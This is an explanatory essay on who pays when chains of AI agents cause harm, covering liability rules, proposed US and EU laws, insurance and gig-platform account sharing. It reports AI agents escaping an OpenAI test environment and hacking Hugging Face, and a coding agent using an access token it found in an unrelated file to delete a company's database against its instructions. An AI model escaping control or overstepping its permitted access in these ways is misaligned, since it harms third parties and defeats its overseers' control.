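California's case is more plainly about OpenAI's own conduct. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks and obstructed the state's investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*). The quoted passages don't date those incidents, but if many came before July, OpenAI will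 find it hard to say that it had no warning.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a poor defence on foreseeability, because a careful laboratory would prepare for a problem that every laboratory knows about, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

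The published evidence helps both sides. METR's account of the shared package store supports the claim that the test environment was flawed, but OpenAI can reasonably say that nobody predicted that hundreds of isolated AI agents would organise themselves into a joint attack. That argument would usually not defeat a negligence claim, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and an AI agent breaking out and hacking somebody is an obvious risk of a hacking test.

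OpenAI's response was also slow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. California will have to persuade the court that a careful company would have acted on them at the time.

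Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on these claims by late November 2026. Even a clear win for California would not settle whether Ben must answer to the shopkeeper for Dana, because one company ran every AI agent in the attack. A court could follow California's reasoning, hold Dana's firm liable for letting its software send private debts to strangers, and still find that Ben had done nothing wrong. The shopkeeper's best approach against Ben would be to ask why his firm printed a column of debts that nobody had ordered, rather than to rely on Dana's mistake. Ana should expect a similar question about why she forwarded the report without reading the appendix.

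## How is a loss shared among several firms in the chain?

Suppose the shopkeeper sues all three firms over the leak of her debts, and a court finds each at fault. Dana's firm sent the details of the debts, Chen's passed the file on without checking it, and Ben's printed it. The shopkeeper has lost $60,000. The court puts 50% of the fault on Dana's firm, 30% on Chen's and 20% on Ben's, and none on Ana. But Dana's firm has no money, so somebody else has to bear its $30,000 share.

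### Three rules for a share that nobody can pay

If the law keeps the shares separate, each firm owes only its own percentage of the loss. Ben pays $12,000, Chen pays $18,000, and the shopkeeper never gets the other half.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $60,000 from Ben, although he was only 20% at fault. Ben then has a recourse claim against Chen. If that claim covers only Chen's own share, Ben recovers $18,000 and bears the remaining $42,000. If she collects from Chen instead, Chen recovers $12,000 from Ben and bears $48,000. Each firm's loss therefore depends on which of them she pursues.

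Reallocation removes that element of luck by dividing Dana's $30,000 between the firms that can pay, in proportion to their fault. Ben pays $12,000 of it and Chen pays $18,000.

| Rule | Ben bears | Chen bears | The shopkeeper bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | $12,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, if she collects from Ben | $42,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| Dana's share reallocated | $24,000 | $36,000 | $0 |

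American states use all of these rules and several mixtures of them. In California she could recover all her lost trade from Ben, but only his share of any compensation for distress. In Texas a defendant normally owes the whole loss only if it was more than 50% at fault. Nobody here was, so she would get $30,000.

The main argument against separate shares is that the shopkeeper chose none of these firms, while Ben and Chen chose their suppliers, or at least wrote the rules their software used to choose them. With separate shares, Ben can save money by buying from suppliers who own nothing, while strangers such as the shopkeeper bear the risk. If Ben might have to pay his suppliers' shares, he has a reason to check whether they could pay.

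Under joint and several liability, however, Ben could lose $42,000 over a report that earned him at most $1,000, mostly through other people's mistakes. The rule also encourages victims to sue the richest firm instead of the most careless one. Reallocation seems the fairest of the three, since the shopkeeper recovers everything and the firms still pay in proportion to fault. But it works only while more than one firm can pay. If Chen's firm fails too, Ben owes the full $60,000.

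### Components chosen while the product is running

So far the shopkeeper has had to show that each firm was careless. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without that proof, and it can also apply to component makers. American courts generally hold a component maker liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially helped fit it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A firm that makes sound brake hoses is not liable when a car company fits them to the wrong car.

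Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, points out that this doctrine assumes a fixed set of components, but an AI agent may pick its components during the job. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the chain's top agent "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never specified.

The double count is a good test because Dana's figures and the trade association's were both correct, and the defect came from adding them together. Under the component rule, Dana and Chen would probably escape liability. Ben's engineers decided how their AI agent selects and combines sources, which seems close enough to assembly even though they didn't pick the figures.

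It is harder to say what the firms should have tested. A car company can crash-test a finished car before it sells any, but the combination of agents behind Ana's report didn't exist until the afternoon she ordered it. A court could instead ask whether Ben's firm limited which suppliers its AI agent could use and checked what those suppliers sent back.

The shopkeeper would face two other obstacles in the United States. Product liability there usually covers injury and damaged property, not lost trade alone. It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a bill for states to adopt that would declare the most advanced models to be products and their developers manufacturers, except where somebody else has substantially altered the model. The bill would also allow joint and several liability along the model's value chain.

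### The European rule

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI that runs in the cloud, as a product. The directive covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose Ana sells a grinder with a built-in AI agent that queries outside services for the best settings. The agent picks Chen's service, which returns a dangerous speed, and the motor overheats and sets fire to a customer's kitchen. The customer must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

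The customer can claim against Ana as the manufacturer. She can also claim against Chen if his service was a component whose defect made the grinder defective, and if Ana controlled the connection. Control includes letting somebody else make the connection, so a general permission to use outside services may well be enough, but courts have not yet decided this. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes to the company that stored and shipped the product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

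Dana is in a better position because the directive does not treat information as a product, so a dataset full of old figures would not make her firm liable. A digital service can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, as a navigation system needs traffic data. Chen's stream of settings fits that description much better than Dana's file.

The directive eases proof in several ways:

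- Once the customer has a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

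Companies can rebut all of these presumptions. For a chain of AI agents, the disclosure rule may matter most, because the firms have logs that the customer lacks.

Firms that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a firm that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. However, customers of small software makers can agree in advance to give up recourse against them. If Chen's firm is small and Ana signed such a waiver, she bears the cost of the kitchen alone. No contract can take away the injured customer's own claim.

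The directive would not help in the two disputes over Ana's report. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property and data used for business. Ana's unsold stock and the shopkeeper's lost trade are financial losses that it doesn't cover. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make claims of carelessness involving AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's law.

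### Whom the American bills would charge

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules, but it isn't clear who would lose those lawsuits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who must pay for damage caused by an AI agent, or how careful its developer has to be.

Three federal proposals would settle part of this question. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a bill from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. In 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of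 the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service).

| Proposal | Who would pay | On what standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Lack of reasonable care, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, however careful they were |
| AI LEAD Act | Operators | The same, but only if they substantially modified the product, deliberately misused it, or must stand in for a developer who can't pay |
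| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators, for hacking | Recklessness, or something nearer to carelessness |
| Trahan's draft | Developers | Liable even if they took reasonable care |

The AI LEAD Act counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so the shopkeeper's loss would qualify. But Chen would face little liability under the Act, because an outside vendor built his AI agent and failing to check a file is neither a modification nor deliberate misuse. The shopkeeper would have to pursue him under state law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict.

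Under the bill, an operator can also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and may then seek the money from the developer. The bill doesn't cover the insolvency of an operator, such as Dana's firm. The shopkeeper could sue the vendor that built the firm's AI agent, but would have to prove that the product was defective or that the vendor fell short in some other way.

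Where a developer and an operator both contributed to the harm, one clause says each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The clause needs redrafting because joint and several liability normally means that each firm owes the whole loss, while a firm that owes only its own portion is separately liable. The difference could be worth half the shopkeeper's loss.

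Accounts of the Hawley–Murphy bill differ on when it would impose liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent could hack. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so a "should have known" standard would make many more developers liable.

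Either version would fill a gap, because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anybody being legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the bill would not help the shopkeeper, because Dana's AI agent was allowed to read the records it sent, so nobody hacked anything.

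Trahan's draft is the strictest of the three. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. At Hawley's Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers. Strict liability spares victims from finding the careless decision inside a system that few people understand. If the vendor behind Dana's AI agent has money, it would also give the shopkeeper a solvent firm to sue. But if Dana's staff had set the agent to send every column it could find, the vendor would be paying for their choice, and its recourse claim would be against a firm that has no money.

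According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some states propose joint liability for developers and operators, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised method of managing risk.

### Indemnities, caps and insurance

Firms can agree who will bear a loss. In an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's loss. Suppose Chen has promised Ben to cover any loss that Chen's figures or suppliers cause. If Ben pays the shopkeeper $60,000, he can recover $48,000 from Chen, which is all but Ben's own 20%.

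However, vendors commonly cap what they will pay, often at a year's fees. If Ben buys figures from Chen once a week at $250, the cap is $13,000, and Ben bears the remaining $47,000. The cap doesn't bind the shopkeeper, who never agreed to it. So joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from a firm in the middle, while caps stop that firm from passing all of it on.

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the model. The AI LEAD Act would make terms that "unreasonably" limit liability unenforceable, whether they appear in a developer's contract with an operator or in either firm's terms and conditions. The Act doesn't define "unreasonably", and a $13,000 cap negotiated between two small businesses might be reasonable.

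An indemnity's value also depends on whether the firm giving it can pay, and Dana's would be worthless. Ben can ask suppliers for proof of insurance, but insurers are still working out what to charge. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li identifies two difficulties: AI agents leave thin audit trails and don't always behave the same way twice.

The price of insurance depends heavily on how often a report causes a loss, which the missing records would show. If one report in 10,000 causes a $60,000 loss, the expected cost is $6 per report. If one in 100 does, it is $600, more than half of what Ana paid. An insurer who can't tell which frequency is closer to the truth has to charge for the higher one or refuse cover.

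Losses can also fall between insurance policies. Li imagines an AI agent that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, which is a matter for professional liability insurance, and another that leaks its login details, which is a matter for cyber insurance. In a third case, two AI agents swap their clients' confidential details while working together, which could involve both types of insurance. The leak of the shopkeeper's debts looks much like this third case, so Ben should ask his insurer about that exact situation before it happens.

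### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At an agreed point, a participant must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, with no right to pass that liability on, or stop and ask a human for new authority.

If the firebreak is at Chen's firm and Chen accepts liability for everything downstream, he bears his own $18,000 and Dana's $30,000. The total of $48,000 is $12,000 more than he would bear under reallocation. Ben bears $12,000. Ben no longer has to investigate firms he has never heard of, and Chen, the only one who deals with Dana, has a strong reason to check her. Chen would want a higher fee for this. A firm with no assets could accept the liability for a low fee because it would never pay, so Ben should insist on insurance or a deposit.

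If Chen prefers to stop and ask, his AI agent has to tell Ben that it wants to buy from Dana, what it wants to buy, and what it will reveal. Ben can then refuse. But asking also tells Ben who Chen's supplier is and slows the job down. If the requests come every few minutes, Ben will soon approve them without reading them.

A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) comes close to requiring this option for some AI agents that act for a user. These agents could not delegate their authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent", and they would have to keep real-time records for the user. If "specific" means a separate approval for every supplier, Ana would have to approve firms she knows nothing about. A rule that required her approval only for new kinds of data or unusual spending would probably protect her better.

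### What these would have done for PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was Cursor, running one of Anthropic's Claude models. The agent ran into a login problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups on that volume. Railway later recovered the data.

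Only one AI agent was involved, but four companies had a part in the loss. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, Cursor and Anthropic supplied the agent that used it, and Railway accepted the deletion without asking anyone to confirm.

Suppose a rental firm had lost $60,000 in bookings and PocketOS had to compensate it. An indemnity from Cursor would cover that only up to its cap. If the cap was a year's fees and PocketOS paid $2,400 a year for the tool, PocketOS would still be $57,600 short. Insurance might cover more, but an insurer could dispute a claim under a cyber policy written for outside attacks, since there was no attacker.

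The new laws would do little better. The European directive excludes companies and business data. The AI LEAD Act refers in its headings to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue contains only individuals and attorneys general.

A stop-and-ask firebreak would have been the most useful, because anyone shown the request would have refused it. Crane says the AI agent already had instructions not to take destructive steps without permission, so the rule needed to be enforced outside the model. Railway's software could have done this by holding every deletion until a person confirmed it. The other kind of firebreak, with Cursor accepting liability for everything its agent did on other companies' systems, would have compensated PocketOS but not saved the database. Cursor would also have had to charge every customer for the risk that some of them leave tokens unsecured.

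### Why partial liability can make chains too long

Firms' liability also affects how many handovers can go wrong. In *The Price of Over-Delegation* (2026), Tomoya Hoshino models a regulator who sets the share of liability that developers bear, and developers who then choose where to divide a sequence of tasks among AI agents. Each handover has drawbacks, such as lost context, extra auditing and blurred responsibility, and a developer who bears only part of the liability only partly takes them into account.

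A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the first handover in a job saves a developer $100, the next $70, the next $40 and the last $20, and each one costs everybody involved a total of $60:

| Share of the cost the developer bears | Cost to the developer per handover | Handovers it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 | 2 |
| 50% | $30 | 3 |
| 25% | $15 | 4 |

Two handovers are best for everyone together. The extra handover at 50% saves the developer $40 but costs $60 in all, a net loss of $20.

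Hoshino proves that developers always divide the work into too many steps if they bear less than the full share. The proof assumes that the number of steps can vary continuously. Because handovers come in whole numbers, a small shortfall may change nothing. In the example, a developer who bears 90% pays $54 per handover and still chooses two handovers.

Full liability isn't always best, because enforcing it costs money. Hoshino's best share of liability is the one at which adding a little more would cost as much to enforce as it would save. The waste that remains at that point grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving the cost would cut the waste to a quarter. If better records make it cheaper to prove who did what, they could therefore be worth more than the legal fees they save.

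This result is theoretical and doesn't show how much a real handover costs. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is another reason to worry about caps and insolvent suppliers. With separate shares, the firms in the shopkeeper's case pay for only half of the harm they cause, so they have too little reason to ask whether the handover to Dana was worth it.

### Should the law require logs and presume who is responsible?

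Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should act before a serious accident forces courts to improvise. Existing rules are designed for cases where a person authorised a particular AI system to act and its developer can be found. A chain like Ana's may meet neither condition.

She wants regulators to require a log at every handover, showing which AI agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. The case for this is strong, because all the sums in the shopkeeper's case depend on the court's finding of 20%, 30% and 50%, and without records from each handover a court would have to guess those percentages. Firms in the middle also have a commercial reason to keep their suppliers secret, so many will not keep and share such records unless the law makes them.

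The proposed log should name the operator as well as the developer. The shopkeeper needs to know that Dana's firm ran the AI agent that sent her debts, and she couldn't learn that from the name of the outside vendor that built it. The log should also record what each AI agent had permission to do, since the vendor may have built a sound product that Dana's staff set up badly.

Lawmakers would still need a rule for dividing the loss. Srinivasan offers three possibilities: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating AI agent, which hands out the work, is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

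One advantage of the presumption is that a victim would know whom to sue. Another is that the developer that designed the handovers would have a good reason to keep the records that could clear it. In Ana's case, the presumption would fall on Ben's firm, which built its own AI agent.

It works less well if the developer and the operator are different companies. If Ben had bought his AI agent from a vendor, the vendor would be responsible for a list of approved suppliers that Ben wrote and the vendor never saw. Chen's AI agent also hands out work, so a chain may have several orchestrators, and the people behind each one could blame the next.

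A court could avoid both problems by presuming against whichever *operator* fails to produce its log for a hop. If Chen's firm couldn't show what it received from Dana and what it sent to Ben, the court would presume that the debts got through because of Chen. Ben could keep his share at 20% by handing over his records, even though they would also show that his AI agent printed a column nobody had asked for.

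## What do gig platforms show about work that is passed on?

Even when a log records the correct account, someone other than its owner may have been using it. Gig platforms, the websites and apps that match people with short jobs, have had this problem for years. Workers use an account to drive for Uber, deliver for Deliveroo or write software through the freelance site Upwork. The platform ties a worker's identity documents, job offers, pay and ratings to that account, and can suspend it if customers complain.

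This works as long as the account holder does the work herself. If she passes a job to someone else, the rating still goes to her, and the customer may never learn who did it. She can lose the account over a complaint, while the person who caused it moves on to another account.

### Freelancers who subcontract

When freelancers pass on work they won online, the person with the well-rated account tends to keep both the rating and the margin. For *Digital Labour and Development* (2017), Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta interviewed more than a hundred online workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Some workers with strong reputations won more jobs than they had time for and passed the extra ones to people who would do them for less. Suppose such a freelancer charges $20 an hour and pays a beginner $8. She keeps $12 and the five-star review. The beginner has nothing to show the next client,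 so he has to come back to her for more work.

The $12 isn't necessarily unfair, since she found the client, may have to correct the work, and suffers if the review is bad. Middlemen can also help beginners. In *Landing the First Job* (2016), Stanton and Thomas studied agencies on oDesk, the site that became Upwork. Beginners in an agency found work more easily and earned more at first than similar beginners outside one, apparently because the agency's name vouched for them. The advantage shrank once good independent workers had reviews of their own. But agency workers had their own profiles, so they could build a reputation while the agency took a margin.

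In Ana's chain, nobody below Ben has a profile she can see. If she gives the report five stars, the rating goes to Ben's firm, and the freelancer who found the warning about hotels can't show that rating to anyone.

### How much a rating says

Ratings also become less informative over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden found that the share of perfect scores on a large online labour market rose from 33% to 85% in about six years, so a score that had once put a worker in the top third came to show only that she wasn't in the bottom 15%.

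Better work may have contributed to the rise in public ratings, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason. The platform also asked clients for private feedback that the worker wouldn't see, and those scores didn't rise in the same way. When the platform began showing averages of the private scores to future clients, they started to inflate too. The researchers think clients don't like to harm someone who needs the work. As the average rises, a four-star rating does more harm, so the next client is even more reluctant to give one. If they are right, this is a case of Goodhart's law in which raters distort the measure out of kindness rather than for money.

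Customers may also be afraid to complain where each side rates the other, because they can get a bad rating in return. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) tested a remedy in a large experiment on Airbnb, where each review was hidden until both sides had written one. Retaliation fell, people wrote more reviews, and ratings came down. But the more honest reviews did not noticeably help to weed out poor listings.

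A worker can also get a bad rating for something she couldn't control. The Guidon, a student newspaper in the Philippines, describes Mark, a rider who delivers for the app Lalamove. The app had no proper system for double bookings, so it recorded his deliveries as late. His ratings fell, the app marked his account "At Risk", and he became less likely to get well-paid jobs. In Sigona and Piemontese's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’*, riders in Birmingham describe platforms blaming them after they had suffered abuse or theft. These individual accounts don't show how common the problem is, but the mechanism is plausible, because a customer whose food arrives cold rates the rider even if someone else was slow.

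Ben's suppliers could suffer in the same way. If Ana gives the double-counted report one star and the system passes that rating down the chain, Dana's firm loses reputation even though its figures were correct.

### Renting somebody else's account

Mark responded by renting a highly rated account for about 100 pesos a day, and he found that other riders were doing the same through a public Facebook group. The system was meant to direct work to good riders, but it had created a market in highly rated accounts.

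Other people rent accounts because no platform would give them one. The Conversation's *I'm always delivering food while hungry* reports on research in one English city in 2021 and 2022. The researchers got to know seven undocumented migrants who delivered food on rented accounts, and interviewed 25 account holders, three of whom rented theirs out. The renters paid £55 to £100 a week and had £900 to £1,500 a month left, so the fee took somewhere between a seventh and a third of what they had before paying it. The account holder did nothing for the fee except pass the platform's checks.

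That sample is too small to show how many people rent. Business Insider's *Nearly half of gig workers sell or share accounts* reports a much larger figure from a TransUnion survey, in which 45% of gig workers said they had rented or sold access to an account. TransUnion sells identity checks, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and those workers may have done anything from letting someone use an account for one evening as a favour to renting out accounts as a business.

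### The Deliveroo ruling

Deliveroo's contract allowed riders to send a substitute openly, which is different from renting an account to someone who isn't allowed to work. In the UK Supreme Court case *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), a union wanted Deliveroo to recognise it for collective bargaining on behalf of riders in part of north London. The union relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects trade union activity only within an employment relationship.

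The court held unanimously that Deliveroo's riders were not in an employment relationship with the company. They had an almost unlimited right to send someone else, which the court considered "totally inconsistent" with such a relationship. The right was genuine, because Deliveroo did not police substitutes or penalise riders for using them. The riders could also turn down orders and work for competitors.

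The ruling concerned union rights, so it didn't decide whether Deliveroo must pay when a rider injures somebody. But it gave platforms a reason not to find out who was delivering, because supervising substitutes would have weakened the claim that riders were independent. The rule on independent contractors gives Ben the same reason to avoid supervising Chen.

### Checking who is at the door

Public pressure, however, pushed platforms to tighten their checks on riders. Hogg (2024), in *A Deliveroo rider bit off a customer’s thumb*, reports that Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat agreed to stricter immigration checks after the government criticised account sharing. In July 2025 they promised more facial verification within 90 days, and Just Eat moved from monthly checks to daily ones, according to The National's *Arrests as food delivery apps vow to tighten checks* (2025). The British government's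 announcement *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* says that checks had led to thousands of riders being removed but that abuse continued.

A face check shows only who was holding the phone at one moment in the shift. People who rent accounts also prepare to lose them. One of the undocumented riders in the English study constantly looked for new accounts in case his stopped working.

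Since 1 October 2026, British law has gone further and made firms higher up the chain answer for illegal working below them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Preventing illegal working and right to work checks* (2026) explains the new code, under which a firm may owe up to £60,000 per worker however many contracts separate it from that person. The Home Office still looks first for the direct employer. A firm further up can protect itself, but only by taking steps in advance:

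- Its written terms must require the next firm to check its workers and must forbid further subcontracting without consent. They must also allow audits and let it suspend or end the contract.
- If workers may send substitutes, it must check each substitute itself before they start. It can't leave this to the worker.
- It needs a reliable way to confirm that the person doing the work is the person it checked. One option is to verify identity again at least once in every 24 hours of activity.

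The code doesn't cover the final customer. Malik, Moncrieff and Young (2026), in *Draft right to work guidance clarifies the expanded regime*, say the key question is whether a business has a contract to supply the work to somebody else. If the same test applied to careless data instead of illegal working, the rule would cover Ben and Chen but not Ana.

It is too early to know whether the rules work. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reports 635 enforcement visits and 635 arrests in warehousing, distribution and delivery in the six months to June 2026, before the rules changed. Visits rose by 147% and arrests by 70%, so arrests per visit fell from about 1.5 to 1. Inspectors were probably reaching places where illegal working was less common, or riders were getting better at avoiding them.

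The rules are also hard to reconcile with the Deliveroo ruling, because a platform that must approve each substitute can hardly claim that riders have an unlimited right to send one. A union could use this in a new case, though riders can presumably still refuse orders and work for competitors.

Riders bear most of the consequences of mistakes in these checks. Sigona and Piemontese found that platforms suspended people without notice, explanation or any way to appeal.

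### Passing the task to a language model

People who work online can also hand a task to software. In 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text, and trained a classifier to recognise AI writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study covered only 46 summaries, and language models are good at summarising, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for crowd work in general.

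Later measurements are similar. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut this share by about half. In a survey of online study participants by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% said they had used a model to answer open-ended survey questions. The true share could be higher because people may be unwilling to admit this.

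A requester can no longer rely on simple tests to find out whether a person did the work. Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent for online surveys that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. With similar software, someone could have an AI agent do every task on their account and collect the pay.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the requester wanted. A company that needs a good summary may be better off with the model. In the second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers who had been told not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords. But a psychologist who pays for human opinions gets nothing useful from a model's opinions. Dana's firm pays its freelancer to check shop records because it wants a person to look at them. If the freelancer pastes each batch into a chatbot, the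 provenance record will show a human check that never happened.

### AI agents that hire people

Since early 2026, people have also been able to take jobs from AI agents. Pereira (2026), in *RentAHuman.ai*, describes a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as inspecting a shop front or collecting a package. Whoever posts the job sets a budget, people nearby apply, and the service holds the payment in escrow until the job is done. According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), most jobs are short. The number of profiles is a poor measure of how much hiring goes on, because people can have a profile without ever finding work there.

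Escrow addresses the worker's worry about whether an AI agent's operator will pay, but it doesn't tell her whom she is working for or why. Suppose Dana's AI agent needs to know what a shop charges for grinders and pays someone $15 to photograph the shelves. If the shopkeeper objects, the photographer has to deal with it in person. She may know only which account the request came from, and the operator behind that account may be as hard to find as the one behind the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer. A platform of this kind should know the legal name of every operator that hires through it, and give that name to a worker who gets into trouble.

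Other markets have no people on either side. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a network where software settles small payments automatically and builds a lasting reputation.

### When the platform has to pay

Platforms have long argued that they only introduce customers to independent workers. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix awarded $8.5 million to a passenger whom an Uber driver had sexually assaulted. The jury decided that Uber had not been negligent but was liable because the driver was its apparent agent, meaning that Uber had led her to reasonably believe he was driving on its behalf. Uber said it would appeal. Thousands of similar cases were waiting. The verdict doesn't bind them, but it gives both sides an idea of what they may be worth.

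The passenger had ordered an Uber, in an app with Uber's name on it, and had never seen the driver's contract. Ana could argue much the same, since only Ben's name is on the report's cover. The shopkeeper can't make this argument, because she never relied on Ben's name.

An outsider needs a rule that doesn't depend on appearances. In September 2026 an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died on a southern California highway after her Uber driver pulled over there. The Associated Press' *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator held Uber liable for the driver's carelessness and rejected its claim to be merely a technology platform. CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026) says Uber had argued that it wasn't responsible for a contractor's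 actions. This kind of liability depends on the company's relationship with the driver, so it could also help a pedestrian who had never opened the app. But an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, and Uber, which sets fares and assigns rides, has far more control over its drivers than Ben has over Dana.

### Europe's rule on middlemen

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is mainly about workers' rights. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can learn how automated systems make decisions about them, contest those decisions, and have a person review the important ones. Workers can also take their ratings with them when they leave.

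A platform could avoid much of this by hiring through other firms, so the directive also covers intermediaries. Someone who works for a platform through a subcontractor must have the same protection as someone the platform hires directly. Countries must set up ways to ensure this, including joint and several liability where appropriate. Under joint and several liability, a worker could claim unpaid wages from the platform if the subcontractor had no money.

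"Where appropriate" leaves governments a lot of discretion. In Germany, where food delivery platforms use subcontractors, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that a ban on subcontracted riders would be very helpful. A ban is simpler to enforce than shared liability, because a rider doesn't have to work out which company owes her what. It suits a platform that sends thousands of riders to do the same job, but Ben buys a different kind of data each week and would have to give up the specialists he needs.

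Most of Europe doesn't yet have either. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating laws, and France was still drafting one. Late countries risk fines, but a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has acted. The delay therefore matters to many of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms.

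### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent's account has the same weakness as a rider's. Suppose Chen's AI agent earns an average of 4.9 stars over 2,000 jobs, and Chen then replaces the model inside it with a cheaper one. The agent keeps its 4.9 rating, even though the old model earned it. There is no face to check, as there is with a rider. Chen could sign a statement of which model and settings he used for each job, but Ben would have to trust the statement or find a way to test it.

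The British rules are a better model. Ben could write most of them into his contract with Chen now, starting with the ban on further subcontracting without consent. He can approve Dana once for a particular kind of data, rather than approving every order.

A well-rated freelancer subcontracts because she runs out of hours, but Chen can run a thousand copies of his AI agent at once, so he will need subcontractors mainly for things his software doesn't have, such as Dana's records. This could leave less work for beginners, whether human or AI, since the highest-rated AI agent never has to turn a customer away. It could also make ratings more useful. Copies with the same model and instructions behave much more alike than two riders who share an account, so their past work is a better guide to the next job. But one fault can spoil a thousand jobs before anyone posts a bad review.

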